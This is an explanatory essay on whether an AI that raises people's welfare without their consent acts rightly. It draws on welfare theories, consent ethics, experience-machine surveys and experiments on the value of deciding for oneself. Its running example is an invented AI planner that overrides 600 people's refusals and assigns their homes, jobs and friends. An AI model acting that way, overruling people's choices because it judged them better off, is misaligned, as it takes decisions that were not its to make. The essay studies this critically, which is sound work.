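# Welfare Gains Without Consent: Judging What AI Does for People

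## What are welfare and consent, and how can they come apart?

Welfare, in moral philosophy and economics, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Consent is a person's informed, competent and voluntary permission for something that would otherwise wrong them. Welfare and consent usually go together because people mostly agree to what they expect to be good for them. But it is sometimes possible to improve a person's life against their wishes or without asking them. Physicians have long faced this problem with patients who refuse treatment, and governments face it with seat belt laws and compulsory pensions. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises it on a larger scale. A system that predicted people well and controlled enough of their circumstances could make whole populations better off by some measure, even if they had refused the change, had never heard of it, or could no longer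 reverse it.

In an invented example of how welfare and consent might diverge, an AI planner assigns homes, jobs and friends to 1,000 people. Its operators first ask everyone whether they want the arrangement, and 600 say no while 400 say yes. The planner goes ahead anyway. A year later, average self-reported life satisfaction has risen from 6.0 to 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction has risen by 1.6 points for each of 950 people and fallen by 0.4 points for each of the other 50. When the operators ask again, 800 people approve.

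In these figures, consent, gains and later approval often diverge. Only 50 people lost anything, so at least 550 of those who said no refused a change that raised their own score. At most 400 of the people who now approve had said yes at the start, so at least 400 moved from refusal to approval. But 200 people withhold approval, four times as many as lost, so at least 150 people gained 1.6 points and still do not endorse the change. Because some people lost, the change is also not what economists call a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

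### What each theory of welfare would count

Life satisfaction is a metric, a measurable stand-in for welfare, and a designer or planner can try to raise it. Whether the 1,000 people are in fact better off depends on what welfare is. Roger Crisp's *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups the answers in the standard way, into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

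Hedonists define welfare as the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, and John Stuart Mill added quality, so that reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of bodily pleasure. A hedonist would judge the planner by how the year felt from hour to hour. A satisfaction score is only indirect evidence of that, since a person can rate their life highly and still spend much of it anxious. To a hedonist, the 600 refusals matter only if being overruled made people feel worse, for example angry or humiliated, and only for as long as the feeling lasted.

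Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists favoured this view partly because pleasure is hard to measure and compare between people, while choices give some outward evidence of what people prefer. The view also explains why a friend who only pretended to care would fail someone who wanted a real one. For the same reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, desire theories usually escape the objection to hedonism based on Robert Nozick's imaginary machine, which supplies any experience on demand.

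On this theory, the refusals look like direct evidence that the planner made 600 people worse off, but the strength of that evidence depends on which desires count. If only present desires count, the planner frustrated 600 of them. Crisp challenges this simple version with the case of an adolescent whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub. He holds a gun to his own head and wants, at that moment, to pull the trigger to spite her. Philosophers have responded by counting desires over a whole life, then by giving priority to desires about the shape of that life, then by asking what the person would want if fully informed. Each revision tends to support the planner's case. A refusal in one week may count for little against decades of wanting the home one now has. People who refuse a life they have never tried may also resemble Crisp's orphan monk, who grew up in a monastery and chooses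 to stay because he cannot conceive of working outside it.

This creates a risk for anyone who uses the theory to defend the planner. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes its users strongly want more every morning, when they have a free supply of it. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, starting the drug makes a person's life better, which few people believe. A planner that shapes what people want could likewise create preferences and then satisfy them, in which case it would have partly caused the 800 approvals.

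An objective list theorist holds that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The theorist would look beyond the survey and ask whether the assigned friends know and help each other, and whether the work teaches anybody anything. Critics find this elitist, and some philosophers compromise by counting an item only when the person also enjoys or wants it. The list can include autonomy, and if it does, the planner took something of value from the 600 even where their scores rose.

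None of these theories determines what the planner may do. Crisp points out that a person could hold a highly élitist view of what makes a life good and also believe, as a strict liberal, that no one may impose it on others.

### Consent as a permission

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, Nir Eyal describes consent as one person agreeing to let another do something to them, under a certain description of what the other will do. A man who agrees to an intimate examination for cancer has not agreed to the same touch for some other purpose. Eyal writes about medicine, where the conditions of valid consent are most developed. There are three: the person must be competent to make the decision, must have the relevant information and, on most accounts, understand it, and must agree voluntarily, which rules out coercion. Courts have disagreed about how much information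 is enough. Some ask what doctors customarily mention, others what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others what this particular patient would want to know.

These conditions apply to the 400 people who said yes. If the operators described the scheme as help with housing and work, those people did not consent to having their friends chosen.

A refusal has to meet a lower standard than consent does. Eyal considers a competent patient who turns down a safe, urgent operation because of a simple factual mistake that there is no time to correct. The refusal is uninformed, yet accepted medical practice forbids doctors to strap the patient down and operate. By that standard, the planner cannot set aside the 600 refusals by proving that the people refusing had misjudged their own futures.

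Valid consent creates a permission. *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) gives the example of a haircut, which is harmless with the customer's consent and a wrong without it, even though the physical act is the same. A preference is an attitude, and it can exist without consent or be absent when consent is given. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) illustrates both cases. Someone can consent to dinner at a friend's favourite restaurant while wanting to eat at their own. And if a prankster throws a bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled inside, the owner can be glad of how things turned out and still be entitled to seek compensation for the bag. So a planner who knew exactly what 1,000 people want would not, on that ground alone, have their permission for anything.

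People who approve of something afterwards are judging what has already been done. Sun describes a patient who agrees to have his broken nose repaired and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting which patients will be happy with the results, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. Sun holds that the surgeon still seriously wronged him. The planner is in nearly the same position as this surgeon. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, gives a reason for agreeing with Sun that does not rest on intuition about the case. People use rights to keep others out, and a right would offer little protection if everyone had to wait and see whether its holder would later approve, so a theft is still a theft even if the owner approves of it afterwards.

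Chwang, by contrast, defends retroactive consent. He takes the attitude behind consent to be not minding, in the practical sense of giving up any claim to complain or be compensated. If that attitude can make an act permissible when it comes beforehand, he sees no reason why it cannot do so afterward, though he concedes that most philosophers reject the idea. Even if he is right, the planner's second survey is weak evidence of consent, because Chwang himself separates consent from approval and gratitude. Some of the 800 may like their new lives and still want redress for the way they got them, and the operators never asked whether they did.

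Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to under stated conditions, such as full information. Doctors appeal to it when a patient arrives unconscious and nobody can find out their wishes. The planner might argue that its forecast showed what the 600 would have chosen had they known how the year would go. Eyal expects the same argument to arise in medicine when patients refuse treatments that reliable algorithms predict they would later be glad to have had. Unlike the unconscious patient, these people could answer for themselves and did.

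### Autonomy, coercion and paternalism

Autonomy is a person's capacity and standing to direct their own life by their own judgement. The definition includes both capacity and standing because the word has several uses. Joel Feinberg distinguished four, as John Christman reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003): the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express sovereignty over oneself. The planner may leave the capacity untouched, since the 1,000 people can reason as well as before. But it reduces the extent to which they actually govern themselves, and it disregards the right of the 600 to do so.

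Coercion means getting someone to comply by force, or by a threat that removes their acceptable alternatives. In *Coercion*, Kiener explains a threat as a proposal to make a person worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. "Take the assigned flat or lose the one you have" is a threat, and "take it and live rent-free" is an offer. The two are harder to distinguish when the planner controls all the housing. Nozick pointed out that "worse off" can mean worse than what normally happens or worse than what morality requires. If a person can get a home only by accepting an assigned job, the proposal may be an offer by the first standard and a threat by the second.

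Paternalism is overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's own good. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without their consent, and it is done only because the actor believes it will benefit them. People who never knew about the act meet the consent condition, as do people who objected. If the planner moved each of the 600 for their own sake, it acted paternalistically towards them. But if it foresaw that the 50 would lose out and moved them because their flats suited other people, it was using them for somebody else's benefit, and a defence of paternalism would not cover that.

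### The measurement gap and the permission gap

A person who objects to the planner may have one or both of two complaints. The first complaint is that the score left out something they value, such as the satisfaction of having found their own friends. The measurement gap is the part of the conflict that arises because the metric omits something people care about. The second complaint is that the decision was not the planner's to make, even if the score is right. The permission gap is the part of the conflict that would remain even if welfare were measured perfectly, because nobody gave permission.

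Researchers who want AI to promote human flourishing have to consider both welfare and consent. In *Positive Alignment*, whose contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) warn against systems that treat well-being as a single objective to maximise. They also contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them towards their own higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. The warning is at least partly about what a system measures, but better measurement would not remove the difference between guidance that users authorise and goals that others impose.

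The obvious fix is to add autonomy to the metric by deducting *c* points for every person whose refusal the planner overrides. Before the deduction, the scheme yields 1,500 points (950 × 1.6, less 50 × 0.4). Overriding 600 refusals deducts 600*c*, so the planner goes ahead whenever *c* is below 2.5. If *c* is 1, the net gain is 900 points, or 0.9 per person, and the scheme still proceeds. If *c* is 3, there is a net loss of 300, and the planner holds back until it finds an arrangement that yields more than 1,800 points before the deduction. The deduction is still worth having. If being overruled really does lower each person's welfare by a point, the original figures overstated the benefit and the new ones correct them. But at any finite value of *c*, a large enough gain lets the planner proceed without anyone's agreement. An infinite penalty would stop it, but that would in effect be a rule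 against overriding refusals rather than a useful score.

A planner that maximises autonomy can even have reason to override people more. Dworkin notes that restricting someone's autonomy now may increase it in the long run, as with laws against drugs that destroy the mind. The planner might therefore forbid a career that would narrow a person's later choices, because doing so would raise its autonomy score.

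One could resist the distinction by making permission part of welfare. Dworkin observes that if a person's good includes being respected as an independent agent with a right to decide, then whether an overruled person ends up better off is no longer a purely factual question. Taken far enough, this would mean that nothing imposed could count as an improvement, and the permission gap would disappear. But Eyal argues that no theory of well-being implies that consent always makes a patient's life better. Some Jehovah's Witnesses believe that they must refuse blood transfusions, but not that a forced transfusion would damn them or damage their integrity. Forcing one on such a person might save their life without spoiling it, but would still clearly breach the consent requirement.

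The existence of this gap doesn't settle how much weight it deserves, and in many cases it deserves none because the act needs no individual permission. Eyal points to changes in traffic rules, which affect many deaths and injuries but which nobody thinks require each citizen's consent. If the planner had only changed speed limits, the 600 would have been in the position of voters who lost. In medicine, Eyal argues, the need for robust consent grows with an intervention's risk, its impact on the person's life, and how much it depends on contested values. Picking people's homes, work and friends goes far beyond setting a speed limit on at least the last two measures.

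## Do people turn down lives and worlds that promise more happiness?

The 600 people who turned down the AI planner are invented, but researchers have put comparable offers to real people. The best-known offer is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, has any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and believes it is all really happening. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life, and presumed that hardly anyone would.

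Nozick was arguing against hedonism. If hedonists are right, a machine that gives more pleasure than ordinary life also gives a better life. People who refuse it seem to care about something besides pleasure, such as actually writing the novel. The argument also applies to any other theory on which welfare depends only on how a life feels. For decades many philosophers treated it as decisive. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) lists more than two dozen authors who stated or implied that it refutes hedonism or all such theories.

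Even if everyone turned down the happier life, that would not prove that contact with reality is good for people. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about it is not necessarily making a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recasts the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which so many people care about reality because it does matter to how well their lives go. This version fails if something else explains the refusals better, and philosophers have been running surveys since about 2010 to find out whether something does.

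### How the answers change with the question

In August 2012, Weijers gave first-year students in two philosophy classes and two marketing classes one scenario each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) chose reality. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) tried a shorter version, and 71% of their respondents turned down the machine.

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the offer. He asked students to imagine learning from a reliable source that they had been living in an experience machine all along and could now leave. He gave each version of the scenario to 24 students. When the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% preferred to stay. When the students learned only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 59% preferred to stay.

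The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the prison result, in which 13% chose reality, as if it were the general answer to the reversed question. But people have reason to avoid prison whatever they think of machines. Monaco is the better test, because students who valued reality for its own sake could have it there without giving up a pleasant life. Half still chose to stay in the machine. With only 24 students, the true share could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%, but even 30% is well above the 16% who chose to enter Nozick's machine from outside.

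De Brigard attributed the pattern to status quo bias, a preference for the present state because it is the present state. Weijers thought the reversed scenarios had only made the bias favour the machine, since it was now the familiar life. He wrote a scenario that favoured neither. A stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, switching between them without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked 77 students which would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family and society, and 54.5% chose the machine.

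Roughly half judged the machine better for a stranger, while only 16% chose it for themselves. Status quo bias cannot explain the whole difference, because much else changed between the two scenarios. The students reading about Boris were choosing for somebody else, and Weijers had told them to ignore dependants and to assume that the machine worked perfectly. An earlier run, in 2011, better isolates the effect of Boris's past. When Boris had only been offered a permanent place in the machine, 45 of 93 students (48%) thought he should take it. When he had already spent half his life there, 75 of 124 (60%) did. This 12-point rise is about a third of the gap between Nozick's scenario and the later Boris one, and chance alone would produce a rise that large about one time in twenty.

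### Disbelief, relationships and reality

About a third (34%) of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave a reason that the scenario had ruled out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Weijers thought another 10% had added to the scenario, for example by finding the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out. Another 9% disliked having to come out every two years, which is part of the 1974 version.

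These answers weaken the result but don't overturn it. If we discard all of those refusals and keep every acceptance, about 31 students still refuse and 13 accept, a refusal rate of 70%. Philosophers are not much better at following the instructions. In a 2018 study by Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had resisted the scenario or added to it, compared with 39% of the laypeople who chose reality.

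When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, a less outlandish offer, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how a person feels but not how they perceive the world, so someone who takes it still sees their actual friends and does their actual job. A person who cares about contact with reality therefore has much less reason to refuse the pill than the machine. The rise fits the explanation that people value reality at least as well as it fits the explanation that they dislike strange technology, such as the machine's tank and electrodes.

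The philosopher Basil Smith offered another explanation in 2011. According to Weijers's summary in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), people who stay want to keep specific things they value, above all the people they know and the place they live in. Someone who leaves De Brigard's machine has to start again among strangers, so on this view staying is a reasonable choice rather than a bias.

*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports two online experiments with American adults that tested the point about relationships. In the first, 140 people considered a permanent place in a machine that was vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life and free of illness. It would simulate improved versions of their favourite people, but they would never meet a real person again. Asked what was best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. In the second, 101 people read the same offer but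 were also told that all their family, friends and dependants had already gone into machines of their own and could not be contacted. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

Support for reality fell from 58% to 32% once the people in it had left. Relationships probably explain much of that drop, but the added sentence also gave people some evidence that the machine is good, because everyone they trust had chosen it. It also removed the guilt of abandoning them, which people may feel even when told to ignore it. Weijers notes that the remaining 32% might be attached to their home or to the chance of meeting new people, rather than to reality itself.

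In his first experiment, people who had felt depressed more of the time during the past week were more likely to accept, as were people interested in virtual reality. He had tested many variables without correcting for their number, and neither pattern was replicated in the second experiment. Still, it would not be surprising if the machine appealed most to people whose lives were going badly. Nozick himself wanted readers to set aside comparisons with a life of torture.

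Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, removed the extra happiness from the Boris scenario, so Boris knew he would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that he should choose the real life. The survey didn't let people answer that the choice made no difference, a mistake serious enough to undermine the survey, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that either life would do.

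A different objection does limit what the result shows. When choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, anyone who thinks reality might have some value should choose it. The vote is therefore evidence that most people give reality some weight, but not of how much. Weijers's version gives some indication of how much. It made the machine far more enjoyable, and support for reality fell from nine in ten to a little under half. Rowland suggests that many people think reality is good for a person in itself but that a large enough difference in pleasure can outweigh it. If so, a planner that counted only pleasure would have a measurement gap, which it could narrow by giving contact with reality its own weight.

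These surveys show much less clearly whether people care about making their own choices inside the machine. Weijers's two runs happened to differ on this. In 2011 he told students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and in 2012 that they only felt as though they did. Support for putting Boris in the machine fell from 60% to 54.5%, a change too small to distinguish from chance in groups of that size. But the students were judging a stranger's welfare, and might have minded more for themselves.

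### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (2006), by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes an argument for detecting status quo bias. The test is to ask someone who believes that increasing some quantity would make things worse whether reducing it would also make things worse. If they say yes, they are committed to thinking that the present level is about the best available, and they owe an explanation. It may be that change is itself disruptive or risky, or that people have adapted to things as they are. If they can offer no such reason, there are grounds to suspect that they favour the present level only because it is the present level.

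We can apply the test to someone who objects to the AI planner choosing people's friends. The quantity here is how much of a person's social life other people arrange. Schools, employers and relatives already arrange much of it by deciding whom a person spends the day with. Would it be worse if they arranged less, and people chose more of their companions themselves?

An objector who thinks this would be an improvement passes the test. They want more choice than people have now, so attachment to the present cannot be driving their objection. An objector who thinks this would also be worse has to defend today's mixture. They might argue that people need some company they would never have picked. If they can say only that this is how people have always made friends, the planner's operators have some reason to discount the complaint, but would still need a separate argument for overriding it.

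### Descriptions of better worlds

The experience machine usually concerns one person's life, but people also tend to reject happier worlds. In a study at a Chinese university, Inglis (2021) described a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like pleasure but no simulated world. Only 5.3% of participants thought this was a good future that people should try to bring about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that applying the machine to everyone may prompt a moral judgement as well as one about welfare, and that some participants may have pictured boredom or found the idea disgusting.

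Most imagined utopias offer much more than that, and people don't rate them very highly either. *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* reports a survey by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He searched existing writing for visions of an ideal world, took the most appealing ones he could find, added some of his own, and had several hundred people rate them online. No description averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale.

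The utopia that scored best was about freedom. People in it can do whatever they want as long as they do not interfere with anyone else's life, and they decide what to buy and sell, how to spend the day and how to educate their children. Karnofsky had not expected this, since his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. He said a utopia he had written around government did "horribly".

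That score reflects more than the appeal of freedom, because the winning description also said that technology had made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they wanted, and that everyone felt happy and fulfilled and had strong friendships. A version without the happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third, which suggests that freedom had some appeal of its own. But people may value being left to do as they like mainly when they expect to have the means to do it.

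Single features scored much higher than whole worlds. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict, and the absence of discrimination by race or gender each scored 4.5 or more. Whole worlds may score lower partly because they combine many features. If a description has ten features and each appeals to 90% of readers independently of the rest, only about 35% of readers will like all ten. The three popular features also each remove something bad, and they let readers assume that the rest of life stays the same.

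Karnofsky's own explanation is that detailed utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because people get much of their satisfaction from facing difficulties, and often form friendships by facing them together. They sound homogeneous because describing one way of living in detail seems like prescribing it for everyone, and any one way suits only a minority. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they could not easily list, so an unfamiliar world always seems to lack something. His example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and music. This makes him picture fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

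Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* has all three features, and Huxley meant them to appall readers. The society is rich, peaceful and technologically advanced. The state engineers and raises every child, monogamy has disappeared, and people pity their ancestors for their strong emotions. One young man recalls with horror that he once had to wait nearly four weeks for a girl he wanted. Karnofsky suspects that turning a utopia into a dystopia takes little skill, because any future described in enough detail already worries readers.

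The novel's best-known exchange contains both complaints someone might make against the AI planner. An outsider known as the Savage tells Mustapha Mond, one of the Controllers who run this society, that he wants poetry, real danger, freedom and goodness. Mond could treat these as omissions and try to supply them. But the Savage then claims the right to be unhappy, and accepts disease, hunger and constant fear along with it. Neither a better-designed life nor a more complete measure of welfare would satisfy that second demand.

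Karnofsky leaves open both that people are right to recoil and that a much better world is possible. He thinks most people living 1,000 years ago would have found a description of the present horrible, although the present is probably much better on the whole. He also notes that attitudes to sex have moved some way towards those in *Brave New World* without the results Huxley feared, because people who want to be monogamous still can be. Changes that sound bad when a reader imagines everyone making them at once often turn out better when people make them separately and gradually. The utopia he finds most plausible lets each citizen pick a world and later come back and pick another.

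This is a good defence of utopian writing, but it is less useful to someone who wants to build a particular utopia. A reader of *Walden Two* may be wrong to imagine that everyone has to live the same way, but people would be right to think so under a planner that arranged everyone's home, work and friends to a single standard. The gradual process that Karnofsky recommends also depends on people being able to decline each step, which the planner's 600 refusers could not do.

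### Refusing an offer and objecting to an imposition

Refusing an offer and objecting to an imposition are different kinds of evidence. Nozick asked readers whether they should plug into the experience machine, Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, and Karnofsky had people rate worlds. None of them asked whether it is acceptable to put someone into the machine, or into a new society, against their will.

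Wanting something is different from permitting others to impose it. Someone who would never donate to the treasury may still vote for a compulsory tax. Similarly, the 16% who chose Nozick's machine did not give anyone permission to plug them in without asking. The 84% who refused it said what they wanted for themselves, which is some evidence that the machine would not be good for them. But they did not say how wrong it would be to plug them in anyway, or whether any gain could justify doing so.

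The Boris scenario includes an imposition, because somebody had been moving Boris in and out of reality for years without his knowledge. Weijers included this to give Boris a divided past, and asked students only about the rest of Boris's life. A student could consistently hold that the machine was the better choice from then on and that whoever had been moving Boris had wronged him badly.

To separate the two, an experimenter would have to keep the life the same and change only how the person came to live it. One group could read about someone who agrees to enter the machine, and another about someone who refuses and wakes up inside it. Both groups would then rate how well the life goes and, separately, say whether anyone acted wrongly. If the second group rated the life just as highly but still condemned the way it began, that would be evidence that people recognise a permission gap. Experiments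 in which people give up money to make a decision themselves come closer to this design, because they can vary who decides while keeping the possible results the same.

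## How much is it worth to people to decide for themselves?

People may insist on making a decision because they expect to make it better than anyone else would. People who book their own flights, for example, know when they want to leave. To find out whether people also value deciding for its own sake, an experimenter has to account for the decision's results and see whether people still give something up to keep the decision. Economists call the authority to make a given choice a decision right. Its instrumental value is the better results it brings, and its intrinsic value is whatever it is worth beyond that. The money a person gives up for the intrinsic value is called the control premium.

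### Putting a price on a decision right

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, devised an experiment to measure the premium and ran it mostly with students in Zurich. Each "principal" starts with the right to run a project and has a partner, the "agent", who may take it over. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions. In most rounds, one version pays the principal more and the other pays the agent more. The person in charge also chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Only that person pays for the effort, in points that are worth money at the end.

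The principal names the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the project, without knowing what effort he has chosen. If his effort reaches her minimum, he takes charge, and otherwise she does. She may lose a project she would rather keep if she sets the minimum too low, or keep one she would rather give away if she sets it too high. Her best strategy is therefore to name the effort at which she would be equally happy with either of them in charge, counting everything she cares about, including any satisfaction she gets from deciding.

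Her answers define two lotteries. The control lottery has the payoffs and odds she would face if she ran the project herself. The delegation lottery has those she would face under an agent who only just meets her minimum and picks the version he prefers. Later in the session, the experimenters showed her both lotteries, mixed with those from other rounds, without mentioning projects, agents or where the lotteries came from. For each one, she stated the smallest certain payment she would accept instead. If being in charge is worth nothing to her in itself, she should state the same payment for both. If she states a higher payment for the delegation lottery, the difference is the compensation she wanted for giving up control.

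This example uses the payoffs from one of the ten rounds and an invented principal who cares only about her average winnings and, perhaps, about being in charge. A failed project pays her 100 points. A successful one pays her 220 if she chose the version and 190 if the agent did. Her best effort level is 60, which costs 36 points, so by running the project herself she can expect 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points. Under an agent whose effort is *e*, she can expect 100 + 0.9*e*, which reaches 136 when *e* is 40. If she cared only about points, she would set her minimum at 40. If she sets it at 60 instead, the delegation lottery is worth 154 points, so she is requiring 18 points more than she could expect from running the project herself, a premium of about 13%.

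### The size of the premium

The 69 real principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher on average than the matching control lotteries. Of these principals, 83% put a positive value on control and 16% a negative one. The average premium was positive in all ten rounds, which differed in their payoffs and effort costs. When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs and costs, the premium roughly doubled too, as if people valued control as a share of what was at stake. But participants earned only about 75 Swiss francs each, so this is weak evidence of how people would value control over a career.

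The researchers also checked whether the principals were confused about luck, and 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own results. The size of the premium is less certain than its existence, because it falls to 7.1% if it is calculated from the lotteries' average payoffs instead of the prices people put on them. Dislike of risk may explain part of this difference. A principal whose project fails has still paid for her effort, so the worst result is usually worse in the control lottery than in the other lottery.

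*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) found a similar premium with a quiz. Participants chose between betting that they would answer one question correctly and betting that a partner would answer a different one. They had already estimated the chance of each, which let the researchers separate a wish for control from overconfidence. Going by their own estimates, participants would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, and were willing to sacrifice 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets. A 2012 version of the paper pointed out that money lost through overconfidence clearly makes people worse off, but money spent on control may not. An AI that stopped people from betting on themselves would correct a mistake if they were overconfident, but might frustrate a preference if they wanted control.

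Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, removed the instrumental value of choosing more directly. They used a series of choices to find two lotteries that a person liked equally, then asked what the person would pay to choose between them rather than let a stranger choose. The 1,422 online participants would pay an average of about 5% of what the lotteries were worth. The median was 12 points on a lottery worth 1,350 on average, or less than 1%. Of the participants, 53.8% would pay something to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing, and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose.

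The premium was probably smaller here than in Zurich because picking between two equally good lotteries takes no skill or effort, whereas the Zurich principals were running a project. The spread between people matters at least as much as the average. A planner that paid everyone the average premium for taking over a decision would overpay the quarter who were glad to be rid of it and underpay those who cared most.

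### Control when the other side wants the same thing

People in the Zurich experiment still valued control when the other player shared their interests. In two of the ten rounds, both versions of the project paid both players the same, so the agent had no reason to choose against the principal. The premium in those rounds was about as large as in rounds with a mild conflict of interest, and significantly larger than in rounds with a sharp one.

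After subtracting the benefit of being able to avoid results people dislike, Bartling and colleagues found that the remaining value of control grew as interests came together. That benefit is larger when interests conflict, so the finding does not mean that people hold on to decisions most tightly when they trust the other side.

Better alignment would remove one good reason to overrule an AI, the risk that its goals differ from its users'. But if the Zurich result carries over to AI, people would still lose something by handing over the decision, and improving the AI's goals would not restore it. It is more doubtful that the premium would rise with an AI's alignment. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people take more satisfaction in a decision when it also benefits someone else. If so, the rise depended on having a human partner who stood to gain.

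*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) repeated the experiment in France and Japan, with a computer program replacing some of the human agents. A principal facing a human agent may want to avoid being subject to his decision (independence), to decide on his behalf (power), or to carry out her own decision (self-reliance). If she faces only a program, self-reliance is the only motive left, because there is nobody to be independent of or have power over. In another version, a program made the choices for a passive human who received the agent's payoff, so power was again a possible motive but independence was not. Subtracting the premiums from one another gave an estimate of each motive.

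People still placed a premium on control when the agent was a program instead of a person. French principals valued it at 36.5 points and Japanese principals at 40.9. Neither independence nor power reliably added to the premium in either country. In Japan, the premium was 21.6 points lower with a human agent than with a program, so people there gave up control more readily to a person.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about AI from this result. The program chose its effort at random, so it was more like a roll of the dice than a capable assistant. The estimate for self-reliance is the whole premium that remained when no other person was involved, so it would include any error common to all versions of the experiment. Freundt and colleagues got a somewhat different result when they replaced the stranger with a coin toss. The average price of choosing fell by half, which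 suggests that it does matter who or what takes over.

Resentment of being managed for one's own good seems to play little part in why people want to decide for themselves. *On the economic value of decision rights* (Meemann, 2023) reports a further laboratory experiment in which people who valued control more tended to have a stronger preference for self-determination, while aversion to paternalism was not a significant motive. If people mainly want to carry out their own decisions, then replacing an overbearing official with a considerate AI would still leave them with most of the loss from not deciding for themselves.

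### What people hand over to AI agents

Experiments with current AI systems are closer to the practical question, but they separate control from results less clearly. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI, which was better at the game than people are. An Advisor suggested trades, a Coach commented on trades the player had drafted, and a Delegate traded on the player's behalf. Players could decline the help on any turn.

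The Advisor was the favourite of 44% of players, while only 19% preferred the Delegate. Yet groups earned significantly more in total only when they had access to the Delegate. The AI's proposals created more joint gains than human proposals in all three games, but players with the Advisor or Coach often changed or ignored them.

Players' preference for the Advisor may partly reflect a control premium, but players who cared only about money would also have preferred it if they expected the Delegate to trade badly. It is also unclear how much they gave up by not delegating. The evidence that players gained personally from delegating was only suggestive, and some of the benefit went to others. When one player used the Delegate, counterparts who did not use it earned 21.6% more, so a player who kept control may have reduced others' earnings more than their own.

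Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about everyday tasks between April and July 2026. Each person saw nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. For each scenario, they rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from none (0) to all (4).

| Area of life | Average share wanted (0–4) |
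|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Across all areas, people gave the AI the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. For mental health and emotional support, they gave it none of the task in 31.8% of answers.

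Much of this reluctance seems to be about the quality of the AI's decisions. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 0.47 points more delegation, while each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with only 0.08 points less. These are correlations, but they suggest that people will delegate more as they come to trust the systems. The sample may already lean toward delegating, since 62% had a positive attitude to AI, and nobody had to live with the results of their answers.

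Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Respondents asked the AI to help or work alongside them in 66.2% of usable written answers and to do the task itself in 48%, sometimes asking for both in the same answer. They explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8%. Others may have taken that right for granted, but the answers are clearer evidence that people want to be involved than that they want a veto.

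### A price for control and a right to it

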